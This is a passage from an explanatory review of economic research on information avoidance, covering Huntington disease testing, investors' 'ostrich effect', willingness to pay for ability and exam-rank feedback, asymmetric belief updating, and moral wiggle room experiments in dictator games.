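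The low testing rate doesn't by itself show that people dread the result. Oster and colleagues point out that people are also slow to do other things that would benefit them, such as sorting out their retirement savings. The beliefs of untested people are better evidence. Investigators examined them regularly for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. Untested people whose signs made the disease more than 99 per cent certain put their own risk at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance of carrying the gene.

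Untested people's life decisions reflected the same optimism. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, but untested people retired no more often than known non-carriers. The pattern was the same for divorce, pregnancy, and major changes to finances or recreation, though the pregnancy figures rest on very few cases.

People with worsening symptoms were the most willing to take the test, though they would be expected to be the least willing if people avoided bad news more as it became more likely. Oster and colleagues explain this with the theory of optimal expectations, in which people who don't know the truth can choose to be hopeful. Suppose that a healthy future is worth 1 to a man, that planning for the wrong future makes him worse off by 0.5, and that he values looking forward to the future 0.4 times as much as the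 future itself. Without the test, he tells himself that he is well and plans for a long life.

If his true risk is p, the test reduces his pleasure in looking forward by 0.4p on average and his losses from bad planning by 0.5p. The net gain is 0.1p, or 0.05 at a risk of 0.5 and 0.08 at a risk of 0.8. If the burden of arranging the test is equivalent to 0.06, he refuses it at the lower risk and takes it at the higher one. If he valued looking forward at 0.5 or more, he would never take it. When he is almost certain to be ill, in the model he plans for the disease even without a test, so the test is worth little again. Oster and colleagues therefore had to extend the model to explain why many people take the test to confirm what their symptoms already show.

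Insurance would cover the test, but many people pay for it themselves, probably to keep the result from their insurer. Since a few hundred dollars buys some protection, fear of insurers is a weaker explanation for refusing the test. That fear also can't explain why untested people underestimate their risk so badly.

The disease itself might explain that. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* examines whether patients lose some of their ability to notice their own symptoms. Oster and colleagues reply that even people with mild signs failed to raise their estimates, and that confusion would not make everyone err in the same direction. Their second point is less convincing, because people who can't notice their own symptoms would err towards optimism. But impaired awareness can hardly explain why so few people take the test before they have symptoms.

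Studies of who collects a result face a similar difficulty. Golman and colleagues describe a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had been tested, 18 per cent never went back for the result, but only 23 per cent of this group said they were afraid of it. Those who said they were afraid made up about 4 per cent of everyone tested, close to the share who refused the herpes tests out of dread.

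### Investors who look away

Investors can usually check what their shares are worth at any time, but Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, and later Sicherman and colleagues, found that they look less often when the market is down. Golman and colleagues call this the "ostrich effect". The pattern could also arise because investors who trade more in rising markets have more reason to check their accounts then.

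This does not explain why the investors studied by Sicherman and colleagues were more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market was up. The market was closed, so a second look could not reveal anything new. They apparently enjoyed looking at their gains. Investors who know that the market has fallen already know roughly what their accounts will show, so by staying away they mostly avoid thinking about the loss. None of these investors paid to stay away, so the studies do not measure how much they would pay to do so. Staying away might even save them money if it stops them from selling in a panic.

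### Why surveys disagree

In the medical studies where an answer was easy to get, most people wanted one. At the end of the herpes experiment, 83 per cent said they would like to know whether they were infected. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, found nearly the opposite when they asked people about future events such as death and divorce. Close to 90 per cent preferred not to know about the bad events, according to the British Psychological Society's *Heads in the sand*. Scientific American puts the number of respondents at more than 2,000, and the pattern was similar in both countries surveyed, Germany and Spain.

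Many did not want to hear good news early either. About a third did not want to know the sex of their unborn child, and three quarters did not want to know the result of a football match they were watching. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero argue that people avoid both kinds of news because they expect to regret asking, whether the news turns out to be bad or spoils the suspense.

The hypothetical nature of the questions can't account for the gap, because the imaginary disease was hypothetical too, and only about 15 per cent refused those tests for good. Oster and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to take a genetic test when the offer is hypothetical than when it is real. Without that bias, the difference between the surveys and real testing might be even larger.

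A more likely reason is that a medical test can bring relief. Someone with a 2 per cent risk of Gangoff disease will almost certainly hear that she is safe, but everyone dies, so a person who asks for the date can at best hear that it is a long way off. This explanation fits divorce less well, because many people would learn that their marriage will last. But those who learned that it would end might spend the remaining years waiting for the divorce, and if the prediction could not be wrong, they would have no obvious way to use the knowledge.

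People also seem more willing to take real tests when the results are useful. Among people with a family history, Oster and colleagues report testing rates of around 60 per cent for breast and ovarian cancer and 40 per cent for colon cancer, where early warning can save lives. When researchers approached people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, only a quarter were interested in a genetic test. The comparison is rough because these groups differ in more than the usefulness of the result.

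Survey answers can predict whether people will avoid information in practice. In research that Scientific American describes, people who had shown a stronger tendency to avoid information in a survey were also more likely, two weeks later, to skip websites with potentially painful facts, such as their own risk of burnout.

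## Paying not to learn how able one is

People who refuse a medical test may fear illness, gossip or their insurer. A rank on a laboratory intelligence test raises fewer of these worries, because nobody else needs to see it and the participant can do little with it after the session. The amount she would pay to learn or avoid her rank therefore mostly reflects how she would feel about knowing it. An experimenter can also give her good or bad news first and see whether that amount changes.

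### Three comparisons and an offer

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, put participants in groups of ten and ranked them by intelligence or looks. Each participant first estimated her chance of holding each of the ten ranks, and earned more the closer her estimates were to the truth. In each of three rounds, she then learned whether she ranked above or below one randomly chosen member of her group, and estimated her chances again.

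The comparisons were truthful but gave only partial information about rank. Someone who starts with no idea of her rank should expect 5.5 on average. If she beats the first person, her expected rank improves to 3.7, and if she loses, it worsens to 7.3. If she beats three different people, it improves to 2.2, though the chance that she is first in the group is still only 40 per cent. The news also depends on luck, because a person of middling ability may be compared with three weaker people or three stronger ones. Since equally able people can get different news, the experiment helps separate the effect of the news from other differences between people who think highly of themselves and people who don't.

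Finally, Eil and Rao asked participants what they would pay to learn their true rank, with a negative answer meaning they would have to be paid to hear it. People who had received good news were willing to pay, while those who had received bad news wanted to be paid. In a control task, where the rank had nothing to do with intelligence or looks, good and bad news made no difference to the demand for more information. Low results therefore reduced people's interest in learning more only when the results were about them.

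Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, asked students a simpler question, whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. Each student stated the probability that she had, then revised it after each of four signals. Each signal indicated that she was or was not in the top half, and she knew it had a 75 per cent chance of being right.

People may boast when asked how clever they are, so the experimenters offered a prize that students were less likely to win if they exaggerated. Suppose a student says there is a 60 per cent chance that she scored in the top half on a test. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 60, she wins the prize if she really scored in the top half. If it is above 60, she enters a lottery for the same prize, and the number drawn is her percentage chance of winning. Now suppose she believes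 60 but says 80, and the computer draws 70. She has to rely on her test score, which she thinks gives her a 60 per cent chance, when an honest answer would have given her 70. She may still exaggerate if she enjoys claiming a high score enough to accept the lower chance. Understating her score can reduce her chance of winning in the same way.

These students, too, could bid to learn how they had performed. In the 2011 working paper, which covers 656 undergraduates, Möbius and colleagues report that a substantial minority were averse to learning about their ability, and less confident students were more likely to be so.

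Both experiments therefore found that people want information more when they expect good news. Of the curves V(p) in the earlier table, only 10p + sin(2πp), which is concave for low beliefs and convex for high ones, fits this pattern by itself. On this curve, a student who starts at an even chance doesn't care whether she learns the truth. A good signal that is right 75 per cent of the time raises her belief to 0.75, where she would pay to know, and an equally accurate bad signal lowers it to 0.25, where she would pay not to know. A straight V also fits if combined with Golman and Loewenstein's model of attention, but Köszegi's form of ego utility predicts the opposite pattern.

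### Does good news count for more than bad?

The same experiments started a dispute over how people respond to the news itself. By Bayes' rule, a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time should triple the odds that a student is in the top half if it is good, and divide them by three if it is bad. Möbius and colleagues measured how far students actually moved, using the logarithm of the odds:

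new log-odds = old log-odds + b × ln 3 after a good signal

new log-odds = old log-odds − c × ln 3 after a bad signal

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and c both equal 1. Students tended to revise their beliefs too little after any signal (b and c were both below 1), which Möbius and colleagues call conservatism. They also revised them more after good signals than after bad ones (b was larger than c), which is the disputed asymmetry.

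Suppose, for illustration, that b = 0.4 and c = 0.3. A student who starts at 50 per cent raises her belief to 61 per cent after one good signal, when she should raise it to 75. After one bad signal she lowers it to 42 per cent, when she should lower it to 25. If she receives one of each, she ends at 53 per cent instead of 50, a small error. But after ten of each she would be at 75 per cent, although the signals cancel out and she should still be at 50.

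Eil and Rao found a somewhat different asymmetry. Their participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they took little account of how strong the evidence was, and their revisions were much harder to predict.

Möbius and colleagues had students do the same exercise about a robot's performance. The biases were much smaller but did not disappear, which suggests that vanity explains much of the error people make about themselves but may not explain all of it. Changes in confidence also affected whether students entered a competition, about equally for students with larger and smaller biases. The more biased students apparently did not know that they were too hopeful, since they could then have discounted their confidence before deciding.

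Other experimenters have not found that good news moves beliefs more than bad news. *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts 2017) reports the opposite. It compares questions about the participants themselves, questions with money at stake, and questions in which participants had no stake. Updating was asymmetric in all three settings and did not differ between them. This is hard to explain by self-image, because people have no reason to prefer one answer to a question they don't care about. The asymmetry may instead come from how people handle probabilities in general.

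People don't seem to favour good news when only money is at stake either. In *Belief updating*, Barron's experiment on purely financial outcomes, participants followed Bayes' rule closely on average. Individuals varied a great deal, but Barron found no sizeable subgroup that gave good news more weight. This result is easier to reconcile with Eil and Rao's, since people may protect their opinion of their intelligence without being optimistic about a gamble.

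Some people may overweight good news and others bad news, in which case a study's average result depends on who is in the sample. To look for such differences, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to Feedback as a Personal Trait*, gave the same people repeated feedback on several cognitive tests. On average, people changed their beliefs too little in response to feedback, but showed no asymmetry between good and bad news. Those who were conservative in this way on one test tended to be so on the others, so conservatism looks like a personal trait. A person's asymmetry was less stable from test to test, which makes it hard to divide people into optimists and pessimists.

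Yet studies keep finding the effect. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, designed a new experiment because earlier studies disagreed about the size and direction of the bias. She found a strong asymmetry in favour of good news, and her control condition suggests that the asymmetry comes from how the news makes people feel.

Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. He varied whether participants expected to learn their true performance at the end of the experiment. Those who expected to learn it weighted good and bad news about equally, while those who did not gave more weight to good news. This fits the theory of optimal expectations, since a participant can enjoy an inflated opinion of herself for much longer if she will never see her real score.

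Drobner's explanation also connects the two halves of Eil and Rao's experiment, since people who decline to learn their rank make sure they never find out the truth. It can explain why the asymmetry sometimes vanishes, but not why bad news sometimes counts for more, as Coutts found, or why there is an asymmetry even for answers that nobody cares about. The safest conclusion is that people sometimes discount bad news about themselves, especially when nothing will contradict them later, and that the size of the effect is uncertain.

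People can also protect their self-image by choosing feedback that is easy to discount, without refusing information or misjudging it. In *Protecting the Ego*, an experiment by Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), participants chose between kinds of feedback that differed in how conspicuous the bad news was. Less conspicuous bad news changed their beliefs less when it was about their intelligence, but not in the control condition. As a group they remained overconfident even though they all received feedback, so counting only people who refuse information would miss them.

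### What students will pay for their exam rank

Unlike a laboratory test, which is over within the hour, a university exam may affect what a student does next. Castagnetti and Rury (2024), in *Student Demand For Relative Performance Feedback*, surveyed six introductory economics classes at a selective public university in California during the 2020–21 academic year. Within 24 hours of the first midterm exam, students could take a survey without knowing its subject in advance. They stated how likely they were to be in each tenth of the class, then made 21 choices that ran from receiving $10 to learn their rank to paying $10 to learn it. One choice was picked at random for each student and determined whether she saw her rank.

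On average, students would pay about $1 to learn their rank. Nearly 43 per cent would pay something to know, 10 per cent would pay something not to know, and almost half would pay nothing either way. As with the energy reports, the average describes few of them. Castagnetti and Rury's figures are consistent with the 10 per cent each paying $3 not to know and the 43 per cent each paying about $3 to find out. An instructor who looked only at the average would conclude that posting everybody's rank slightly benefits the class, and would overlook the students who would pay not to see theirs.

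The 10 per cent probably understates the share of students who dislike knowing their rank, and Castagnetti and Rury treat it that way. Classmates' results often affect grades at this university, so knowing her rank helps a student decide how hard to work and whether to take more economics. If that help is worth $3 to her and seeing her rank would bother her as much as losing $2, she will pay up to $1 to see it, and she will not be counted in the 10 per cent even though she dislikes knowing.

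Students' prices were unrelated to how they had done in the exam or how they thought they had done, which contradicts the pattern in both laboratory experiments. Castagnetti and Rury suggest that the educational setting may be responsible. One possible reason is that exam ranks are useful to students. A student who fears that she is near the bottom may dread learning her rank but also need it most, and the two effects could cancel out. The methods also differ. The news Eil and Rao's participants received depended partly on luck, whereas the students' expectations came from their own histories and everything else that makes some students more confident than others. I.Q. ranks and exam ranks may also matter to people in different ways. One classroom study can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that the laboratory pattern isn't a general rule.

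Women were willing to pay about $1 more than men to learn their rank, and neither exam results nor beliefs explained the difference. Earlier studies had found either no difference between the sexes or more avoidance among women, so this result needs to be replicated.

Students' guesses of their rank were typically off by about 19 places on a scale of 100. Those who learned their rank said they would need to study more hours to get the grade they wanted, and thought themselves less likely to be in the top half of the class for ability. The news was useful but unwelcome to many of them. Students who would have paid to avoid it responded no differently from the others. An exact rank may leave less room for interpretation than a signal that is wrong a quarter of the time.

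Learning their rank had no detectable effect on students' final grades overall, but those who ranked better than they had expected did worse than similar students who had not seen their rank. If confidence mainly made people work harder, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, the good news should have helped these students. They may have decided that they could relax.

### Hearing how other workers did

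Many employers tell workers how they compare with their colleagues, hoping they will work harder. In *To Each Their Own*, Lim (2026) tested who wants this information and who responds to it. The 793 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, did the same task in two periods and earned a fixed amount for each unit of work. Before the second period, they stated what they would pay to learn the average performance of 100 earlier workers, either before they started again or after they had finished.

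Workers gave a separate price for each possible result in the first period, so Lim could see how the same person's price changed with her performance. This avoids a weakness of the classroom study, which compared confident people with unconfident ones. The stated prices decided who got the information in only 10 per cent of cases. In the rest, Lim randomly assigned workers to learn the average before the second period, after it or not at all, and so could measure how the information affected both people who wanted it and people who did not.

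| Group | Share of workers | What they would pay | Effort when told beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 32% | Nothing, before or after the task | No change |
| Stress-avoidant | 15% | Something to avoid hearing before the task, nothing either way afterwards | No change |
| Competitive | 23% | More, the better their own result | Up 8.7% |
| Learning-oriented and others | 30% | Something at every level of performance, before or after | Stronger response than when told afterwards |

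The competitive group behaves much like Eil and Rao's participants, and Lim's model shows how a taste for comparison could produce this behavior. Suppose a worker earns 10 cents per task and expects the others to have averaged 50 tasks. She compares herself with them only once she knows their actual average. Each dollar she earns above their average earnings then gives her an extra 20 cents' worth of satisfaction, and each dollar below takes away the same amount.

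If the worker would do 60 tasks when left alone, the comparison makes each task more rewarding and she does 72. After allowing for the extra effort, she is 32 cents better off, so she would pay up to that much to be told. If she would do only 40 tasks when left alone, she now does 48, but she is 12 cents worse off because she still falls short of the average. She would pay up to 12 cents not to be told. Output rises by 20 per cent in both cases, so an employer who looked only at output would judge the policy a success for both workers in this example.

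The stress-avoidant group has another motive. These workers did not mind hearing the average once they had finished the task, although a poor comparison should still have hurt if they were protecting their opinion of themselves. Many wrote that knowing it earlier would cause stress or distract them. They resemble the people in Huck, Szech and Wenner's experiment who preferred not to know their rate of pay while they worked. Lim's 15 per cent and Castagnetti and Rury's 10 per cent are similar figures, but they may refer to different kinds of people.

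The division into four groups also partly reflects Lim's theory, which specified in advance the patterns to look for. When a language model sorted the workers' written explanations without that guidance, it produced only two clusters. In one, people's prices hardly varied with performance and they did not change their effort, while in the other, prices rose with performance and people worked harder. The stress-avoidant workers did not form a separate cluster. Still, their prices are consistent with their explanations, and paid online participants have little reason to invent a dislike of being compared.

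Giving everyone the average before the task makes workers better off overall, judged by what they would pay. Lim calculates that telling the stress-avoidant group afterwards instead would raise the total benefit by up to 48 per cent. If that figure compares the two policies for the same workers, and the whole gain comes from the delay for this group, a typical stress-avoidant worker dislikes hearing the average nearly twice as much as a typical worker in the other groups values it. Employers could apparently delay telling the stress-avoidant group without losing output, since these workers worked no harder when they knew the average.

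## Paying to go on thinking oneself decent

A selfish choice can damage a person's opinion of her character, just as a low test score can damage her opinion of her ability. But she can often make one without finding out whether it hurts anyone. Economists say people have moral wiggle room when uncertainty about the harm they cause makes it easier to act selfishly and still think well of themselves.

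The term comes from an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007, which Bénabou and Henkel describe in their survey. In this dictator game, the dictator chooses between option A, which always earns them $6, and option B, which always earns them $5. The recipient's earnings, however, depend on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

| Dictator's choice | Conflicting version | Harmless version |
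|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

Nineteen dictators knew they were in the conflicting version, and 74 per cent of them chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four dollars more. Another 32 knew there were two versions but not which one they were in. They could find out free by clicking a button, but only 56 per cent did. Of those who didn't, 87 per cent chose A.

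In Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), some dictators were in the conflicting version but did not know it at first. Among them, all those who did not click the button chose A, and three quarters of those who clicked chose B. Overall, 37 per cent of this group chose B, half the share among dictators who had known from the start.

### Why selfishness and altruism both fail to explain it

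A purely selfish dictator takes A in either version, so she has no reason to press the button. But only 26 per cent of the informed dictators acted selfishly, while 44 per cent of those given the button did not press it.

Altruism can't explain the difference. Suppose a dictator values a dollar for the recipient as much as w dollars for herself. In the conflicting version, A is worth 6 + w to her and B is worth 5 + 5w, so she chooses B if w is above 0.25. If she doesn't know the version, A is her better choice and is worth 6 + 3w on average. If she clicks to find out and w is above 0.25, she will choose A in the harmless version and B in the conflicting one, which is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Clicking therefore gains her 2w − 0.5, which is positive whenever w is above 0.25, so anyone who would choose B in the conflicting version if they knew should also click.

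Now suppose w is only 0.1, but knowingly leaving the recipient with $1 would lower the dictator's opinion of herself by an amount worth $1. If she knows she is in the conflicting version, A is worth 6.10 − 1 = 5.10 to her and B is worth 5.50, so she chooses B. If she clicks to find out which version she is in, she can expect 6.50 in the harmless version and 5.50 in the conflicting one, or 6.00 on average. If she takes A without clicking, she can expect 6.30. She would therefore pay up to 30 cents not to know, as long as staying ignorant doesn't itself make her think less of herself. She would look generous in the part of the experiment where she knows the version and selfish in the part where she can avoid finding out, although her values are the same in both.

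This is the self-signalling explanation, and it depends on ignorance being a decent excuse. Almost everyone who doesn't click goes on to choose A, so not clicking is some evidence of selfishness. Bénabou and Henkel argue that the excuse works if ignorance is less damning than a knowingly selfish choice, perhaps because ignorance is easier to forget or to blame on inattention. The excuse is also better if many other people fail to pay attention, since ignorance is then weaker evidence of bad character.

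### The result replicates, but the rate varies

In groups this small, the difference between 26 per cent acting selfishly and 44 per cent avoiding the information could easily be due to chance. Later experiments have removed most of that doubt. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40 per cent avoided information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

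*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies that used the moral wiggle room game itself. Of 3,332 participants, 45 per cent stayed ignorant, almost the same share as in the original experiment. But the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent between studies, and some experiments, including one in Norway, found no effect. In pilot studies, small changes to the wording greatly changed how many people looked. According to Big Think, participants in the meta-analysis came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States and made their decisions in laboratory tasks, so the 40 per cent figure is not a good guide to how often people look away in daily life.

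In the original design, clicking took a little effort and delayed the dictator's payment, which may have led some dictators to stay ignorant. Larson and Capra repeated the game on paper with 54 students, half of them dictators. A dictator opened one folder to learn the recipient's earnings or another to stay ignorant, so both choices took the same effort. She then collected her own money from an envelope and put the recipient's share in a box, so the experimenters could not find out what she had chosen. Even so, 53 per cent stayed ignorant, and all of them chose A.

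These dictators were probably protecting their self-image. They can't have been protecting their reputation with the experimenters, and the recipient would not know who they were. They may still have cared what the recipient would think, because a recipient who gets $1 can't tell whether the dictator knew that would happen.

Grossman's 2014 experiment tested how much the default matters. Some dictators learned the recipient's earnings only if they clicked, as in the original experiment. A second group had to say whether they wanted to know, and a third would find out unless they asked not to. Far fewer dictators avoided the information when they had to choose, and almost none did when they had to ask not to see it. Bénabou and Henkel see this as a sign that dictators were protecting their self-image, because it is harder to think of oneself as kind after openly refusing to find out. In the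 example above, if refusing openly lowered the dictator's opinion of herself by more than 30 cents' worth, she would rather know.

Larson and Capra's dictators also had to choose explicitly, and about half still chose ignorance. But fewer than 27 people faced that choice, so the true rate could be far lower.

Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, written by the researchers behind the meta-analysis, gives some evidence on who avoids the information. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who were given the information automatically. If 60 per cent look, the 40 per cent who don't would have acted altruistically about ten points less often than average if someone had told them. So avoiders are somewhat more selfish than other people, but many of them would have been generous if they had known. The self-signalling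 explanation predicts this, but we would also expect it if many avoiders simply hadn't bothered to click.

### What people give up

Unlike dictators who ignore a free button, about 30 per cent of the participants in Serra-Garcia and Szech's envelope experiment, described earlier, paid to avoid information. They gave up 10 cents to avoid seeing whether the envelope contained a $10 donation, then chose between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves.

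Some of them gave up much more than 10 cents. Suppose a participant values a dollar for the charity at 40 cents. If she doesn't look in the envelope, she takes the $2.50 for herself, because the envelope holds $5 on average, which is worth only $2 to her. If she looks, she donates when she finds $10, which is worth $4 to her, and takes the $2.50 when the envelope is empty, for an average of $3.25. Not looking therefore loses her 75 cents on average, and if she also pays 10 cents to avoid looking, she must value not knowing at 85 cents or more. A participant who would take the $2.50 even if she saw the $10 loses only the 10 cents.

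In Serra-Garcia and Szech's experiment, just under half of participants left the envelope shut when looking was free, and 70 per cent did when it cost 10 cents. The second figure is harder to interpret, because people can use a small charge as an excuse not to look. Momsen and Ohndorf, whose work Bénabou and Henkel also summarise, ran a market in which buyers could find out whether a product harmed others. Nobody seemed to avoid the information when it was free, but some buyers did once it cost two euro cents. If the 10-cent charge had a similar effect, the rise to 70 per cent exaggerates how much participants minded the expense. A charity is unlikely to think badly of someone who leaves an envelope shut, so the main audience in Serra-Garcia and Szech's experiment, apart from the participant herself, was the experimenter.

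People also pay to avoid the decision altogether. In Dana, Cain and Dawes's $10 dictator game, 28 per cent of dictators took $9 to leave. Many of them may have ended up richer by leaving. A dictator who felt obliged to give $3 would have kept $7 by staying, so she was $2 better off with the $9. Leaving cost her $1 only compared with keeping the full $10, which she could not bring herself to do.

Broberg and colleagues used a similar design but asked dictators for the smallest sum they would accept to have their decision erased. According to Bénabou and Henkel, 64 per cent would accept less than the full amount they were given to divide. This probably shows how many people give reluctantly, but they would not necessarily all leave the experiment with less money than if they had stayed.

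Bénabou and Henkel think self-image probably played a part in both experiments, since people may remember leaving less clearly than keeping the money. But leaving also protected the dictator's social image, by avoiding the recipient's judgement. The 28 and 64 per cent therefore don't measure how many people pay to protect their own opinion of themselves, and that share may be much smaller.

Lazear and colleagues let participants choose between playing a dictator game and taking a smaller sum that left the other person with nothing. A significant fraction took the smaller sum, although the overwhelming majority gave something when they had to play. Bénabou and Henkel attribute this to self-image as well. But the recipient can see how much a dictator gives, so a wish to look generous to the recipient would have the same effect. Other economists have suggested that people stay out of the game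 because they don't want to give and are afraid of being tempted to. Bénabou and Henkel reply that the temptation most likely comes from the shame of acting selfishly, so self-image would still be the explanation.

A field experiment by Adena and Huck better separates self-image from social image. Customers booking opera tickets online saw an appeal for disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some could skip it, while others had to donate or tick a box that read "No, thank you" or "I have donated already". Customers gave less when they could skip the appeal. The opera house knew who had donated in either case, so Bénabou and Henkel rule out social image as the explanation. But customers who could skip the appeal may also have given less because they didn't notice it.

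### Taking away the dictator's own money

Inattention could explain much of the other evidence too. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by changing one thing in the moral wiggle room game. The $6 or $5 that would have gone to the dictator went to a third participant instead, so the dictator could no longer gain by being selfish. If she wanted to think of herself as fair, she could look and then choose the fairer option at no cost. She therefore didn't need to stay ignorant to protect her image, though she might have had other reasons to.

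Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 participants in all. They ran the fourth in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and the others online. Four of the studies used a tenth of the original sums.

| Study | Paid by A and B to the dictator (or third participant) | Avoided with own money at stake | Avoided with only others' money at stake | Share of avoidance due to image | Share implied by the older method |
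|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 and $0.50 | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 | $0.60 and $0.50 | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | $0.60 and $0.50 | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 (laboratory) | $6 and $5 | 62% | 41% | 34% | Not measured |
| 5 | $0.60 and $0.50 | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 | $6 and $5 | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

In the first study, 67 per cent of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 54 per cent did when it wasn't. Image therefore accounts for 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19 per cent of the avoidance. More people avoided the information when their own money was at stake in every study, though the difference was only marginally significant in the fifth. Image accounted for less than half of the avoidance in each.

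The older method compares the share who stay ignorant with the share who act selfishly when they know the consequences, and attributes the difference to image. This can understate the role of image because it leaves out selfish people who stay ignorant to feel less selfish. It can also overstate it by including generous people who overlook the button that reveals the consequences and are then glad of the extra money. In these studies, the older method made image look about twice as important as the direct test did.

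In the final version of Exley and Kessler's paper, image concerns account for 14 to 34 per cent of the avoidance, though they warn against relying on the exact numbers. Other summaries, such as Bénabou and Henkel's, give 19 to 34 per cent, the range in the 2021 draft, which covered only four studies. The two highest estimates come from the two studies with the larger sums, so image may matter more when more money is at stake, but two studies are too few to be sure.

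Exley and Kessler's model clarifies what the test measures. In it, m is what the information is worth to a dictator, k is the trouble of getting it, and µ is the benefit to her image of staying ignorant. She stays ignorant if m is less than k + µ when her own money is at stake, and if m is less than k when it isn't. The difference between the two rates of ignorance is therefore the share of people for whom m lies between k and k + µ, who would have looked if they had not been concerned about their image. It excludes a dictator who enjoys the excuse but would have been too lazy to look anyway.

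The test assumes that only µ changes when the dictator's money goes to someone else. If people are also less attentive to a game that can't earn them anything, more of them will miss the button, and the estimate for image will be too low. To check this, Exley and Kessler added a version to the fifth study in which the dictator received both players' earnings, so she had more money at stake than in the original game and nobody to be selfish towards. In this version, 55 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant, compared with 56 per cent when only other people's money was at stake, so attention to one's own money seems to make little difference.

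The comparison may also overstate the role of image. When her own money was at stake, a dictator with w = 0.1 and no concern for her image would take A whatever clicking revealed, so she would have no reason to click. When the money goes to two strangers, being kind costs her nothing, so even mild kindness gives her a reason to find out which option is better for them. If she clicks only in that case, the comparison counts her as protecting her image.

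### Confusion and inattention

Paying the dictator both amounts also showed how careless people can be with their own money. Option A paid her 70 cents in the conflicting version and $1.10 in the harmless one, an average of 90 cents. If she clicked to see which version she was in, she could get $1.00 or $1.10, an average of $1.05. More than half of the participants gave up that average gain of 15 cents by not clicking, and hardly anyone could have had a moral reason for doing so.

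Many of those who avoided the information seem to have chosen between A and B more or less at random. In the first study's harmless version, B paid both players less than A. When only strangers' money was at stake, 3 per cent of those who knew this chose B, compared with 29 per cent of those who had to click to find out. About 54 per cent of the second group did not click, so 29 per cent is roughly what one would see if all the non-clickers had tossed a coin. When the dictator's own money was at stake, 13 per cent chose B, which suggests that about a fifth of those who stayed ignorant chose it. B always paid them less and did the recipient no good on average, so these people were either careless or mistakenly thought that B was the kind option. If careless people choose A as often as B, around two fifths of those who stayed ignorant in the original game were careless.

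Exley and Kessler also tested other reasons people might not click. Some participants may dislike favouring one stranger over another, or may fear learning that they are in the worse version of the game. When they changed the payments so that neither reason could apply, avoidance among people deciding for strangers fell from 54 to 44 per cent. When they also made participants say explicitly whether they wanted to know, avoidance fell from 45 to 20 per cent in the study that tested this.

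This weakens the argument from Grossman's experiment. An explicit choice reduced avoidance by more than half even among people whose image was not at risk, probably because they noticed the information or no longer thought that seeing it would mean an extra screen. With the original payments and the dictator's own money at stake, an explicit choice cut avoidance from 65 to 21 per cent. That is close to the 20 per cent among people deciding for strangers, so image may explain very little of the avoidance that remains when the choice is explicit. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different studies with different payments.

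Confusion about the rules is probably a smaller problem than inattention. Bénabou and Henkel cite research by Koppel and colleagues in which 22 per cent of participants misunderstood important aspects of the ordinary dictator game. But Exley and Kessler's participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could play. When they saw the payments without having to click, 97 per cent chose the option that was better for both players. They could follow the game, and most of them cared at least a little about the other players, but many didn't bother to click for the information.

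Some results are still hard to explain by inattention. Grossman and Hua report that people readily click to see the information when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. Bénabou and Henkel describe three experiments in which far fewer dictators avoided information about their own earnings than about the recipient's. That could be because people pay more attention to their own money, but Exley and Kessler found little sign of such a difference when they paid dictators both amounts.

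The best way to reduce avoidance depends on its cause. If people miss information because they aren't paying attention, showing it to them is enough. People who are protecting their self-image may look for another excuse, and a moral appeal could make them more determined to find one. Vu suggests playing down the moral side of such decisions and making the ethical option the default, but researchers have not yet systematically tested whether a less moral tone reduces avoidance.

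### How far the prices survive

Exley and Kessler suspect that this criticism applies even when people pay to stay ignorant, although paying seems to require attention. They ask whether people may pay to avoid information partly to save themselves time or thought. People who looked in the envelope because of the 10 cents had evidently noticed the money, but some of the 30 per cent who gave it up and left the envelope shut may not have noticed it, or may not have thought it worth the trouble. After all, more than half of Exley and Kessler's participants gave up an average of 15 cents when no one else was affected. To find out how many of the 30 per cent were protecting their image, researchers would have to offer the same 10 cents to people who were choosing between two charities and could not keep any of the money.

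Inattention is a weaker explanation for leaving a dictator game, because the dictators had already decided how to divide the money when they were offered $9 to leave, and they had to respond to the offer. They may still have wanted to avoid something besides shame. Exley and Kessler suggest testing whether people would be as reluctant to face a donation request if they were giving away someone else's money. If they were, much of what looks like paying to protect one's image would be paying to avoid the bother of deciding.

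## Controlling what one comes to believe

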